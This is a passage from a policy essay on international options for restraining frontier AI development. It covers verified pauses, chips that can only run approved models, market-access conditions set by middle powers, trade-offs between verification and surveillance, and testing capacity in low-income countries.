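Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and cite surveys in which many experts give figures around that level. Their conclusion is hard to avoid if the risk is that high and a halt would remove most of it, but both conditions are disputed. A halt could fail if one state ran a secret project while the others kept their promises, which Scher and colleagues admit is possible. They also accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and suggest building up to the agreement in stages.

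A group of researchers proposed a variation in October 2026, and two of them describe it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group estimate that such a pause could last a decade or more. This approach would need fewer inspectors in the long run, since nobody has to check whether a chip is training a model if it can't train one. But the millions of ordinary AI chips already in use would need monitoring until their owners replaced them.

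### Selling only to countries that agree

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that doesn't need the United States or China to sign. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil, South Korea and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release tests and independent audits. They would share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, and try to agree a common programme before the Geneva summit in June 2027.

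Some evidence supports relying on trade. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them. A developer that needs revenue to pay for its next model can't easily give up the European, Indian and Japanese markets at once. It might well give up one small country's market, so the members would have to act together.

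Restricting market access has less influence over a model that nobody sells. The prototypes behind the Hugging Face attack were for internal use, and a military project would need no customers. The members could partly close this gap by setting conditions for the company as well as the product, for example by refusing to buy from any developer that doesn't let auditors examine its training sites. These conditions still wouldn't constrain a developer that gives its weights away or a government that wants the model for itself.

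### Would restraint hand the lead to a rival?

A country that pauses frontier AI development alone may only change who builds more advanced systems first. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused, someone else might catch up within a couple of years.

This is a strong argument against a unilateral pause, but a weaker one against a verified agreement. An agreement would also affect America and China differently. A freeze would preserve America's lead in existing models, which China might resent, but it would also stop America from extending that lead, which Americans might resent more. A pause triggered by a dangerous test result would be easier to accept than a general freeze, because neither country would know in advance whose model it would stop.

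Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI risk, doubt that a treaty will happen. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they point out that it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. They expect a deal only after an AI accident with many deaths, and warn that nobody yet has the technology to check whether China is complying. If they are right, the time to develop meters, test sites and inspection rules is before an accident, because leaders negotiating in a crisis would have to use whatever existed.

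### Secrets and surveillance

Every compliance check reveals some information to outsiders. A network tap could reveal how a developer trains its models, and an inspector could be a spy. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and regard it as the central political difficulty for some agreements. It is a good reason to use the least revealing method that works. A power meter on the supply cable can suggest that training is under way without exposing any code. Inspectors would need more access only if the meter's readings didn't match the operator's declaration.

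The same systems could help a government control its own people. A register of chips shows who has computing power, and a switch that stops forbidden training could also shut down a critic's website if its servers used the same chips. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to very large amounts of compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is the greater danger to freedom, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could become impossible to remove from power. They may be right, but the agreement they propose would also restrict what some researchers may study and have officials interview them about their work. A treaty covering a few hundred data centres is easier to reconcile with a free society than one covering every group of 17 chips. As costs fall, a fixed limit on dangerous abilities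 would push any regime towards covering such small groups.

### Countries that can't test

A standards body that refused chips to badly regulated countries could end up punishing them for being poor. The roughly 25 countries that the World Bank classes as low-income have six AI incident response teams between them, so most have none. Rich countries have about 500. A country without a team could fail a review despite having done nothing wrong, and then lose access to the technology it needs to catch up.

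Powerful states also vary in their ability to oversee AI. Delo reports that China has no central AI safety agency and that some of the officials responsible lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that have no authority to demand access to a company's most advanced model.

Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest regional institutes that would test models on behalf of several countries and could check them in languages that British and American testers don't speak. If a five-person response team cost $500,000 a year, 20 teams would cost $10 million, less than the American testing agency's budget. Recruiting and keeping trained staff would be harder than funding the teams.

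Poorer countries also need a say in the rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues against leaving the rules to democracies alone, and says the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks should have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. The case for including them is practical as well as moral. A developer that can't train a banned model at home will look for a country with cheap electricity and no inspectors, and a government that had no part in writing the rules has less reason to turn it away.
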